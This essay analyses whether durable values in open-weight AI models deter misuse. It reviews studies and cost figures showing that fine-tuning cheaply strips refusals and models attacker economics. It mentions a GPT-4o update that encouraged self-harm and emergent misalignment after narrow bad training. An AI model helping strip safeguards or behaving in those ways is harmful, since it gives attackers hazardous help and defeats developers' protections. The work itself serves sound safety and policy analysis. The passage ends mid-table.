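# Do durable values in an AI model reduce misuse when its hazardous capabilities remain?

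## What durable values are, and why hazardous capability can outlast them

Durable values are dispositions that developers train into an AI model and that other people cannot easily train out. The simplest is refusal, in which the model declines a request for harmful help, such as writing working ransomware. Broader dispositions, such as honesty or concern for the people a request could hurt, make up what some researchers call a model's character.

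Most refusals are not durable. Anyone with a copy of a model can train it further, and a short course of training usually stops it from refusing. The hazardous knowledge remains in the copy, so a stripped model (one whose refusals have been removed by someone other than its developer) can give the hazardous help its developer tried to withhold.

### Where a model's knowledge and its refusals come from

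A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that set these strengths are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

Developers set the weights in two main stages. In pretraining, they put billions or trillions of examples through the network, much of it text from across the internet, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a broad range of information, normally including a good deal of biology and computer security. Post-training follows and needs less computing power. Developers show the model examples of the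 answers they want, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The model normally learns to refuse harmful requests at this stage.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples chosen to make the model assist with harm.

Models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes as the key stage for developing their core knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies to the same effect and adds that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has learned it. Later training seems to change models less deeply. *Deep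 Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and that a little more fine-tuning can restore what the wrapper hid. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policy readers, makes the same point by calling refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic".

A model can know something and decline to share it. Here, "knowing" means only that the weights are enough to produce a correct answer, and "willingness" means only how likely the model is to produce that answer when asked. Developers can deliberately separate knowledge from willingness. A helpful-only model, for example, is trained to comply with every request, and laboratories use such models to study what their systems can do.

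### Character, and what durability means

Character is harder to define than refusal. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, defines it as the stable behavioural dispositions that shape how an agent handles ethically significant situations, especially ones involving ambiguity or conflicting considerations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used realistic conversations to train a model towards specific traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. One kind of scenario tests whether the model acknowledges uncertainty instead of overstating a scientific conclusion.

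Later training can weaken a trained trait even when no one intends it to. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) trained compassion for animals into a model and then fine-tuned it on ordinary material. Fine-tuning on examples of helpfulness pushed the model's compassion scores more than one standard deviation below those of a base model without the compassion training. Fine-tuning on code left the scores about level with the base model's. The paper suggests that the later training may have suppressed the compassion without destroying it, much as Jain and colleagues found for capabilities.

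A person who wants harmful help only needs to suppress the model's values, but a developer trying to prevent that help gains little by suppressing the model's hazardous knowledge, because the next round of fine-tuning can bring it back.

A model's values are also linked in ways that nobody designed. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. For example, when researchers fine-tune a model to write insecure code, it begins to behave badly in settings unrelated to code. OpenAI saw this in its reasoning model o3-mini after rewarding incorrect answers in a single domain, and the effect was stronger in a helpful-only version than in one trained to refuse harmful requests. These links make values less durable in one respect, because a little narrow bad training can change a great deal at once. But Jagadeesh and colleagues also report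 that good conduct learned in health conversations spread to other subjects. If values are that closely linked, removing a model's refusals may leave some of the rest of its character in place.

### Who holds the weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A service-only model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. Some models fall between the two, such as those that customers can fine-tune but not download, and those whose weights are published under a licence that restricts their use.

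Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. OpenAI can publish a better version of that model, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded.

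Malicious actors can also obtain weights that a developer never meant to release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats theft as a serious possibility, although it records no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Usually, though, they download weights that developers have released openly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best service-only ones, depending on the capability.

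Whether any of this leads to harm depends on uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an actor could already do with other sources. A model that repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was worried about "novice uplift", in which people with limited scientific knowledge become able to create dangerous weapons. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI was more concerned about people copying threats that experts already understand than about wholly new ones. Knowledge already in the training data is therefore a central part of the problem.

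### Four protections

Durable values affect what a model is willing to do. They are stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has them unless an attacker removes them. Developers may try to produce them through broad character training, or through tamper-resistant training, which is meant to make a model hard to alter for harmful purposes, even for someone who has its weights. MacAskill and Davidson use "character" more broadly, to include the standing instructions and output filters around a model. Copying only the weights leaves these out, so they don't count as durable values here.

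Developers can remove hazardous knowledge from a model by filtering it out of the pretraining data, or they can try to erase it afterwards, which is called unlearning. A model that never saw detailed material on dangerous pathogens can reveal much less once it stops refusing. Bengio and colleagues call careful filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. However, O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

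Capability limits restrict which models a developer releases. A developer can publish the weights of a weaker model and keep a stronger one on its servers, or give access to progressively larger groups and watch for trouble before going further. Releases are usually judged by marginal risk, the amount a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that each release in a series can look acceptable next to the one before, while the total risk rises substantially.

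Access controls determine who may use a model and how their use is monitored. They include identity checks, classifiers that block harmful inputs or outputs, monitoring and bans. For example, a provider might close an account that asks a series of worrying questions about toxins. These controls work well only while the provider runs the model. A developer can release a filter with open weights, but Casper and colleagues note that a user who has the model can trivially disable the filter.

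The four protections do not all fail at once. Once a malicious actor has the weights on a private machine, access controls no longer apply, and capability limits have already either held this model back or failed to. The model's values and any knowledge removal remain in the weights. If nobody removed the hazardous knowledge, or the removal did not hold, the model's values are the developer's remaining protection inside the model.

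### The question, and two answers

If a malicious actor holds a model's weights and the hazardous knowledge is in them, the protection from hard-to-remove character is a matter of degree. It depends on the actor, since many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards and a few have plenty of both. It also depends on how much money, skill and time someone needs to get harmful help out of a safeguarded model.

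Durable values might reduce misuse by covering cases that rules miss. A developer can train a model to refuse everything on a list, but a person planning harm can get around the list by splitting the work into steps that each look innocent. Writing about AI character in general, MacAskill and Davidson argue that AI systems will regularly face high-stakes situations where instructions are absent or contradictory, and that their dispositions will then determine what happens. In one of their vignettes, a doomsday cult member planning a biological attack orders DNA samples and laboratory equipment from various suppliers, and an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company notices suspicious orders going to one address. If its developers trained it just to do its job, it does nothing with the information, but if they trained it to be a good citizen, it contacts the authorities. A rule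 about individual orders would probably have missed the pattern.

The argument could be extended to downloaded models. An attacker can target refusal directly because it is a single habit, whereas a broad character affects behavior in many situations, including some the attacker has not thought to test. If that character were only partly removed, the model might still decline requests or give warnings at inconvenient moments for the attacker. Jagadeesh and colleagues offer some early support, since their trait-trained model resisted harmful fine-tuning better than a comparison model did. However, they call the evidence preliminary and have not yet separated the effect of the traits from that of reinforcement learning in general. *The Open-Weight Problem* offers a more modest hope, that safeguards could at least be made harder to remove, which would be an improvement because removing them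 is trivial today.

In the cult vignette, the logistics company controls the AI, so the story shows how character could protect the public when a model works for someone other than the attacker. It offers little evidence about a model on the cult member's own computer. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge this limit. They list fine-tuning among the ways many users will be able to overcome character, along with jailbreaking (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards) and dividing up tasks. Most of their replies concern companies with some freedom in how they design a product, or people without firm wishes, such as a voter unsure how to think about an election, whereas someone set on an attack has firm wishes. In their closest reply to the problem, they imagine a settled social norm of criticizing leading companies for allowing fine-tuning that removes ethical constraints. Such a norm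 could well change what companies offer, but it would not affect model weights already on a private disk.

A sceptic would answer that whoever controls the hardware can retrain any model that runs on it. Training put the values into the weights, and more training on different examples can change those weights again. No provider is watching, failed attempts carry no penalty, and the attacker can keep an untouched copy and start over as often as needed. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so in practice defenders can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They doubt that current methods achieve even this, since an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

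A safeguard can be useful even if it eventually fails, just as door locks stop a fair number of burglars even though they can be broken. The comparison is weaker for software, because one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, so nobody else has to repeat the work. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether each malicious actor must remove the safeguards or can download a copy without them. It also depends on how removal affects the model. If durable values were so bound up with a model's abilities that removing them made it noticeably worse at biology or programming, they would reduce uplift even after a successful attack. If the abilities remain intact, the only protection is the time and money that removal takes.

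## The cost argument: which malicious actors a removal barrier would stop

Making a model's values expensive to remove stops an attacker only if every other way to get the same help is also too expensive for them.

Computer security has an old method for working this out, which Schneier (1999) described in *Attack Trees*. The attacker's goal is the root of a tree, and the ways of reaching it are branches. The goal costs as much as the cheapest branch if the branches are alternatives, or as much as all of them combined if the attacker must complete every one. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, presumably because thieves would then hire thugs to make threats.

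### Four routes to harmful help

Someone who wants harmful help from an open-weight model with durable values has four alternatives, each with its own cost:

- S, the cost of stripping this model
- D, the cost of finding and running a copy that someone else has stripped
- A, the cost of getting the help from another model that will give it
- T, the cost of training a comparable model from nothing

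The actor pays the least of these, m = min(S, D, A, T), and a route that doesn't exist counts as infinitely expensive. Durable values raise S from an old value S₀ to a new one S₁. If the other costs stay put, the minimum goes from m₀ = min(S₀, D, A, T) to m₁ = min(S₁, D, A, T). Let M be the actor's means, the most that person can and will spend on getting a model's help. The barrier then stops exactly the actors for whom

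m₀ ≤ M < m₁

The barrier stops only people with at least m₀ but less than m₁, because those with less than m₀ could not get the help anyway and those with m₁ or more still can. However well the developer trains the model, m₁ cannot exceed the lowest of D, A and T.

A comparison of routes to harmful help has to count skill, time and risk as well as money, so the same route is harder for some people than for others. It also has to compare routes that give help of the same quality. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, notes that a cheaper model can cost more overall if it produces more false leads, because someone has to check them.

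Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, used T as the target for a safeguard. They wanted to make a released model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that "an adversary would rather start from scratch". To measure this, they compare the computing needed to reach a performance level p on the harmful task from two starting points:

saving(p) = C(random network, p) − C(released model, p)

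An ordinary open model saves an attacker a lot of computing, because most of the training is already done. A perfect safeguard reduces that saving to zero. Reducing it further gains nothing, because the attacker would then train a new model instead. Henderson and colleagues define a second measure for attackers who have few training examples. It compares the performance of the released model with that of a random network when both are trained on the same number of examples. A safeguard can therefore increase the amount of data an attacker needs, as well as the amount of computing.

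### A worked example

Suppose a developer publishes a model with some dangerous knowledge. All the figures below are invented, and every actor faces the same prices.

| Route | Ordinary refusals | Durable values, no stripped copy | Durable values, one stripped copy online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip this model (S) | $100 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Download a stripped copy (D) | none exists | none exists | $50 |
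| Use another model (A) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Train a comparable model (T) | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| **Least cost (m)** | **$100** | **$20,000** | **$50** |

With ordinary refusals, harmful help costs $100. Durable values cost 500 times as much to remove, but the minimum cost of harmful help rises only 200-fold, to $20,000, because an attacker can instead use a weaker model and pay for the extra expert work it needs. The barrier stops a lone attacker with $2,000 and a small group with $15,000, but not a gang with $200,000. Someone who would give up after spending $20 gets no help in either case.

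Suppose one person then strips the model of its values and posts the result. Finding the copy and getting it to run takes $50 worth of time, so the lowest cost of getting a stripped model falls to $50, less than it was with ordinary refusals. Stripping the original still costs $50,000, but nobody needs to do it again, so the barrier no longer stops anyone.

S and D are therefore linked. When stripping costs $100, almost anyone can strip a model and share it with the rest of the world. At $50,000, far fewer people would do so, and perhaps nobody would for a while, which may be the main benefit of a high removal cost. But one sharer is enough, so the barrier depends on how much the most committed potential sharer would pay. That sharer need not be planning any harm. A company might want to sell an unrestricted model, or a hundred hobbyists who dislike refusals might put in $500 each. At present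 prices, many people are willing to share stripped models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of stripped versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

A shared copy has drawbacks for the person who downloads it. Whoever altered the model may have damaged it or planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Casper and colleagues note that models that pass through many hands are more prone to this. A hosting site can also take the copy down, though it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. These drawbacks keep D above zero, but probably not by much.

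### Other models as substitutes

Henderson and colleagues noted that malicious actors can get around access controls on one model by turning to an equally capable model, if one is openly available. The same applies to durable values, even if nobody ever strips them from the model. A developer who spends heavily on a removal barrier therefore gets little protection unless the other developers of comparable open models do the same.

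Durable values may not reduce misuse. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie's essay on American policy towards open-weight models and biosecurity, notes that Meta made its most capable model proprietary while Chinese companies kept publishing weights. An American rule on durable values could raise S for American models without changing A.

Attackers can find better substitutes for some kinds of misuse than for others. Many models can write a persuasive scam message, so A is close to zero there and the values of the newest model hardly matter. Fewer can find a previously unknown flaw in well-tested software or work out why a difficult biological experiment keeps failing, so for such work A may be high for a time after the first capable open model comes out. That time may be short, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, a review by a research organisation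 that tracks trends in AI, reports that frontier performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year.

### Who falls between the old cost and the new one

Malicious actors differ widely in their resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting AI companies' research secrets, sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The smallest operation has roughly one person with limited expertise in information security, several days and up to $1,000. The largest has 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. These are budgets for breaking into an organisation, so they give only a rough idea of what the same people would spend on a model. But they differ by a factor of a million, and any one barrier will make a difference to only a narrow band of attackers.

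The least committed malicious actor is the impulsive user, who asks for harmful help in a moment of anger or curiosity and gives up after ten minutes. An ordinary refusal is usually enough to stop this person. Because they wouldn't fine-tune a model anyway, making fine-tuning harder adds almost no protection. It could help only indirectly, by keeping someone else from packaging a model stripped of its values as an app that anyone can open.

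An unskilled lone attacker has a plan, a few thousand dollars and weeks to spare, but doesn't know how to train a model. Durable values are most likely to stop this kind of attacker, whose main limit is skill. The attacker may manage to remove ordinary refusals by following someone's instructions, but removing values that resist the usual methods would take judgement about what has gone wrong and what to try next. However, downloading a copy with the values already removed takes hardly any skill, so whether durable values stop this attacker depends almost entirely on whether such a copy exists.

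Schneier's rule for adding up steps also matters for the lone attacker. Getting help from a model is one step in a biological attack, which also needs materials and laboratory work. A barrier in the model changes nothing if the attacker already can't manage those other steps, but if the attacker can only just manage them, a barrier that adds a few thousand dollars could be enough to make the attacker give up.

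A criminal group wants a profit, so it cares about the cost of each successful crime. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a capable professional hacker has several weeks and up to $10,000, and that a syndicate has ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million. Removing a model's values is a one-off expense, so $50,000 spread over 500 victims adds $100 per victim. The group's running costs may well be larger. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* says that open weights replace a provider's fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and checking. Skilled labour is then the most likely constraint, and durable values increase the labour needed only once. The group also has reason to fear detection on a monitored service, which makes a private copy worth paying for. Once it has removed a model's values, it can sell access, which lowers the cost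 for people who could never have done the work themselves.

A scientist with expert knowledge of biology needs less help from a model and can ask for it in pieces that look like ordinary research, possibly without removing the model's values. Money and time may not limit someone with a salary and a laboratory, but fear of detection probably does, because colleagues, employers and suppliers can all notice something odd. Removing the values may still require machine-learning skills the scientist lacks, but the scientist is unusually well placed to put together the training examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck obtaining training data can be. If it is a meaningful one, it will hold back amateurs far more than experts.

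States have plenty of the resources needed to remove a model's values. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution as 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million, and say the top nations can mount more than 100 of these a year. A removal cost of $700,000 would be 7 per cent of a $10 million budget. A state could also train its own model. Fear of being identified might constrain a state, but only by pushing it from foreign providers towards weights it can run in private.

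The routes compare differently for a thief or insider who takes private weights, because nobody has posted a stripped copy of a model that never left its developer's servers. There may be no open model to match it, and training an equal would be very expensive. S is then the smallest of the four costs, and raising it raises the minimum directly, so in theory durable values should help most here. But anyone able to steal the weights is likely to have considerable means. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate but much better access. A syndicate with $1 million could probably pay for removal as well as theft. A disgruntled employee acting alone perhaps could not, though until the weights are out, fear of detection is likely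 to constrain such a person more than lack of money.

However, an insider can often choose which model to take. A helpful-only model or a base model has no refusals to remove, so durable values in the finished product would not protect a developer that also stores such versions. If the thief publishes the weights, other people can attempt the removal too, and D starts to fall.

### Why the barrier decays

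Removing a model's values gets cheaper with time, and so do the alternatives. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute the falling cost of training to chips that do more computing per dollar and algorithms that need less computing for the same result. The effects of these two improvements multiply. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

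Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4 times a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, because of better algorithms, the computing needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Combined, these gains would cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

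If the cost of removing a barrier falls by a factor of r each year, a barrier that must still cost B dollars to remove after t years has to cost B × rᵗ to remove today. To keep the removal cost at $10,000 or more for three years, the developer needs it to be about $27,000 today at the hardware rate. At the combined rate, it needs to be over $700,000, because 4.2³ is about 74.

Newer figures give some idea of how reliable these rates are. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. It rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Willison (2026) reproduces a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that the cost of training a model at the level of GPT-2 had fallen from about $43,000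 in 2019 to about $73, a factor of about 2.5 each year.

| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Removal cost needed today to keep $10,000 for three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4 times | $27,000 |
| Hardware only, Epoch AI's newer estimate | 1.49 times | $33,000 |
| Training a model at GPT-2's level | 2.5 times | $156,000 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.2 times | $741,000 |

The fastest rate probably overstates how quickly S falls for a particular model. If removal takes a fixed number of training steps on a fixed network, better methods for pretraining new networks do not make those steps cheaper, so the hardware rate is a better estimate. Attackers may also find methods that need fewer steps, but we can't estimate how quickly from pretraining trends. The wages of the people who do the work may not fall at all.

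The combined rate fits T better. Suppose a model costs $10 million to train, another invented figure. If training costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, a comparable model would cost $100,000 in a little over three years and $10,000 in just under five. At a factor of 1.4 a year, the same declines would take nearly 14 and more than 20 years. Since no removal barrier is worth more than T, even a perfect safeguard on that model would, at the faster rate, lose its value against an attacker with $10,000 within five years.

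New releases lower A as well. Developers can't recall published weights, so A for a given dangerous ability is its lowest value across all the open models that have ever had that ability. Even if a developer puts a stronger barrier on its next model, an attacker will use last year's model if it can do what they need.

### Whether larger models would hold out longer

Removal might cost more on bigger models, and that could make up for some of the decay. A simple way to express this is a power law:

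C = C₀(N/N₀)ᵏ

Here C is the removal cost for a model with N parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), C₀ is the known cost for a reference model with N₀ parameters, and k sets how steeply cost rises with size. For a model ten times larger, removal costs ten times as much if k is 1 and 100 times as much if k is 2.

This calculation sets N₀ at 7 billion and C₀ at $200. The $200 is a rough guess at the computing cost of overcoming the most resistant models so far, the filtered ones that O'Brien and colleagues built at about that size. It is higher than the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues suggest. For a 70-billion-parameter model, N/N₀ is 10, so with k at 1, removal costs $2,000, which is below the $10,000 barrier even on the first day. For the barrier to last three years at the combined rate, removal would initially have to cost $741,000, about 3,700 times C₀, which requires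 a k of nearly 3.6.

One training step costs roughly in proportion to the size of the model, so k is about 1 if large and small models withstand the same number of steps. A k of 3.6 would mean that the larger model withstood around 370 times as many. But larger models tend to learn more from each example, so they may need fewer steps, not more, to recover a lost behaviour.

Removal costs more for a much larger model, reaching $20,000 at 700 billion parameters with k = 1. That cost stays above $10,000 for about two years if it falls at the hardware rate, and for about six months if it falls at the combined rate.

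Most of the inputs are guesses. C₀ depends on how much recovered ability counts as success, which researchers usually judge by test questions that are only a proxy for dangerous ability. The value of k is almost unknown, and Casper and colleagues treat the effect of model size on such safeguards as an open question. The yearly rates are extrapolations, and the $10,000 target is a judgement about which attackers matter. The calculation is still useful for ruling things out, because it shows that at around 70 billion parameters, today's removal costs would have to rise by orders of magnitude before the barrier was much of an obstacle to anyone with $10,000.

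### What a temporary barrier could still do

Defenders of durable values can accept most of this and reasonably reply that small obstacles deter casual actors. Plenty of people will misuse a tool that already works but won't spend an evening getting one to work. Even a barrier that takes $100 and a few hours to remove might prevent a good deal of harassment and petty fraud, provided no copy without the barrier is easy to get. It would do less to prevent rare attacks by determined people, who account for most of the concern about biology. Barriers also become less effective once somebody publishes instructions for getting past them. Henderson and colleagues mention a Reddit tutorial advertised as a way to remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, in five seconds.

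Coding agents weaken the barrier where it looked strongest, against attackers who lack the skill to fine-tune a model. These agents are models that write and run programs with little supervision, and fine-tuning is largely a matter of writing and running programs, so an unskilled attacker can pay for a good agent instead. The barrier then becomes the agent's price, which is falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models. If that trend continued, help from an agent that costs $1,000 today would cost between $1 and $8 in three years. An agent on a monitored service could refuse to strip safeguards from another model, so its values and its provider's monitoring offer some protection. But most of the work looks like ordinary machine learning, and an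 attacker can run an open agent at home.

The best argument for a temporary barrier is that it gives other defences time. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors. Leading developers keep an advantage as costs fall, because the improvements that help small actors catch up also let large investors build something better. They can use that lead for defence. In cyber security, an advanced model could find vulnerabilities before weaker models exploit them, and even a few months' delay could let software makers fix many of them. In biology, Pilz and colleagues warn, attack may have too great an advantage over defence for better models to offset. The delay would then have to cover slower work, such as building the means to detect an outbreak and produce vaccines, and three years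 might not be enough. In either field, the delay lasts only while the minimum cost of getting the capability stays high, and a single copy posted with the barrier removed can end it immediately.

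## Experiments on removing refusals

Durable values would have to withstand tampering better than ordinary refusals, which developers did not design to survive it. In 2023, researchers began measuring what it costs to remove these refusals. One early experiment cost less than 20 cents, and another cost less than $200.

### The first results

In 2023, researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could use and fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the work, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), reports that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, was enough to override many of its safeguards. Ten examples were also enough for Llama-2-Chat.

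The altered models complied with requests unlike the ten examples, including requests for malware. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model to program, so the models must already have had that ability. The brief also concludes that fine-tuning mostly removed a guardrail and exposed the underlying behaviour. Customers could weaken refusals by accident, since training on popular, harmless datasets also weakened them, though by less.

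Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned a much larger model that anyone could download. Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. They spent less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744, or 95 per cent, and the fine-tuned model refused five. When they added 103 requests about copyright, a subject their fine-tuning had left out, the fine-tuned model's refusal rate was only 1.9 per cent. Its score on a standard test of general knowledge rose from 62 to 63 per cent.

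These sums cover computing and training examples but not the researchers' time and skill, so they are closer to the price for someone who already knows what to do.

### Why refusals come away so easily

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared models with and without safety training and found that they differed mainly in the first few tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time). Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a refusal made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. After the first few tokens, a safety-trained model continues much as it would have without the training, so little stops it from helping if it doesn't begin by refusing.

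Refusal also depends on a small share of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies of which parts of a model produce it. In one of them, Chen and colleagues (2025) attributed more than 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety behaviour to as few as 5 per cent of a model's neurons, or computing units. Du and colleagues (2025) found that post-training changed how a model represents refusal but kept its representations of knowledge. A person can therefore alter how a model represents refusal and leave most of its knowledge in place.

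A third explanation is that safety training uses far less data than pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Ji and colleagues (2025) that further training erodes a behaviour faster when the behaviour was learned from less data. Further training therefore tends to move a model back towards what it learned in pretraining.

The evidence for a separable refusal mechanism has limits. If refusal depended entirely on a few parts of a model, holding those parts fixed during fine-tuning should preserve it. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites two lines of research in which this was not enough to keep the models safe. So although changing a small part of a model can remove its refusals, protecting that part does not preserve them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that researchers have located refusal only in particular model families, and that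 this does not show safety as a whole to be "merely an appended filter". Honesty or concern for other people could be spread more widely through a network than refusal is.

### Newer and larger models

Models improved greatly after 2023, but their refusals did not become much harder to remove. *Illusory Safety* (2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found the same weakness in the latest models that DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let outsiders fine-tune. *RefusalGuard* (2026) again used only ten harmful examples to fine-tune Gemma 2 from Google and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters from Alibaba. Refusals collapsed in all of them, and Gemma 2 then refused fewer than 30 per cent of harmful requests.

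In the broadest comparison, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. They scored the harmfulness of the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and a high score required an answer that was compliant, specific and convincing. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90 per cent of their original score on a general test, because an attack can make a model compliant but damage it so badly that its help is worthless. Even with this condition, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

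Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on two larger models, in which greater size gave no protection against the same attack. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

They also tested whether a developer's ordinary post-training leaves any protection after an attack. It seemed to leave a little in the Qwen3 family, where the post-trained 4-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models were usually slightly more harmful than their base models after an attack, apparently because they wrote better answers.

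There is less evidence on the largest models. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that someone has demonstrated targeted removal on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, in July 2026, and the article says nobody outside the company can tell how that model behaves when someone tries to remove its safeguards. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it too big for anyone's home computer, but the article calls this a logistics barrier and not a safety property. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, similarly say that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors.

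### The Safety Gap study

A model that never refuses is dangerous only if it has dangerous knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) therefore measured models' dangerous knowledge separately from their compliance with harmful requests, before and after removing refusals. They removed refusals by further training and by editing the weights directly. They studied Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

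For knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The researchers took whichever option the model rated most probable, so a model could not hide its knowledge by refusing. For willingness, they wrote a separate set of 1,111 openly harmful requests and used an automated rater to judge how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two results:

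effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this figure after removal minus the figure before it.

Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80 per cent of the test questions correctly and complies with 5 per cent of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. Removing its refusals leaves accuracy at 80 per cent but raises compliance to 90 per cent, so its effective dangerous capability rises to 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, a gap of 0.68. A smaller hypothetical model with the same compliance rates but 50 per cent accuracy goes from 0.025 to 0.45, a gap of 0.425. The refusals were equally effective in both models and were removed equally completely, so the second gap is smaller only because the smaller model knows less.

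Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals hardly changed accuracy in most of the real models but usually raised compliance sharply. The table shows their biology results for the models whose refusals they removed by training on harmful examples, with the gap calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
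| Llama, 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama, 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | −0.15 |
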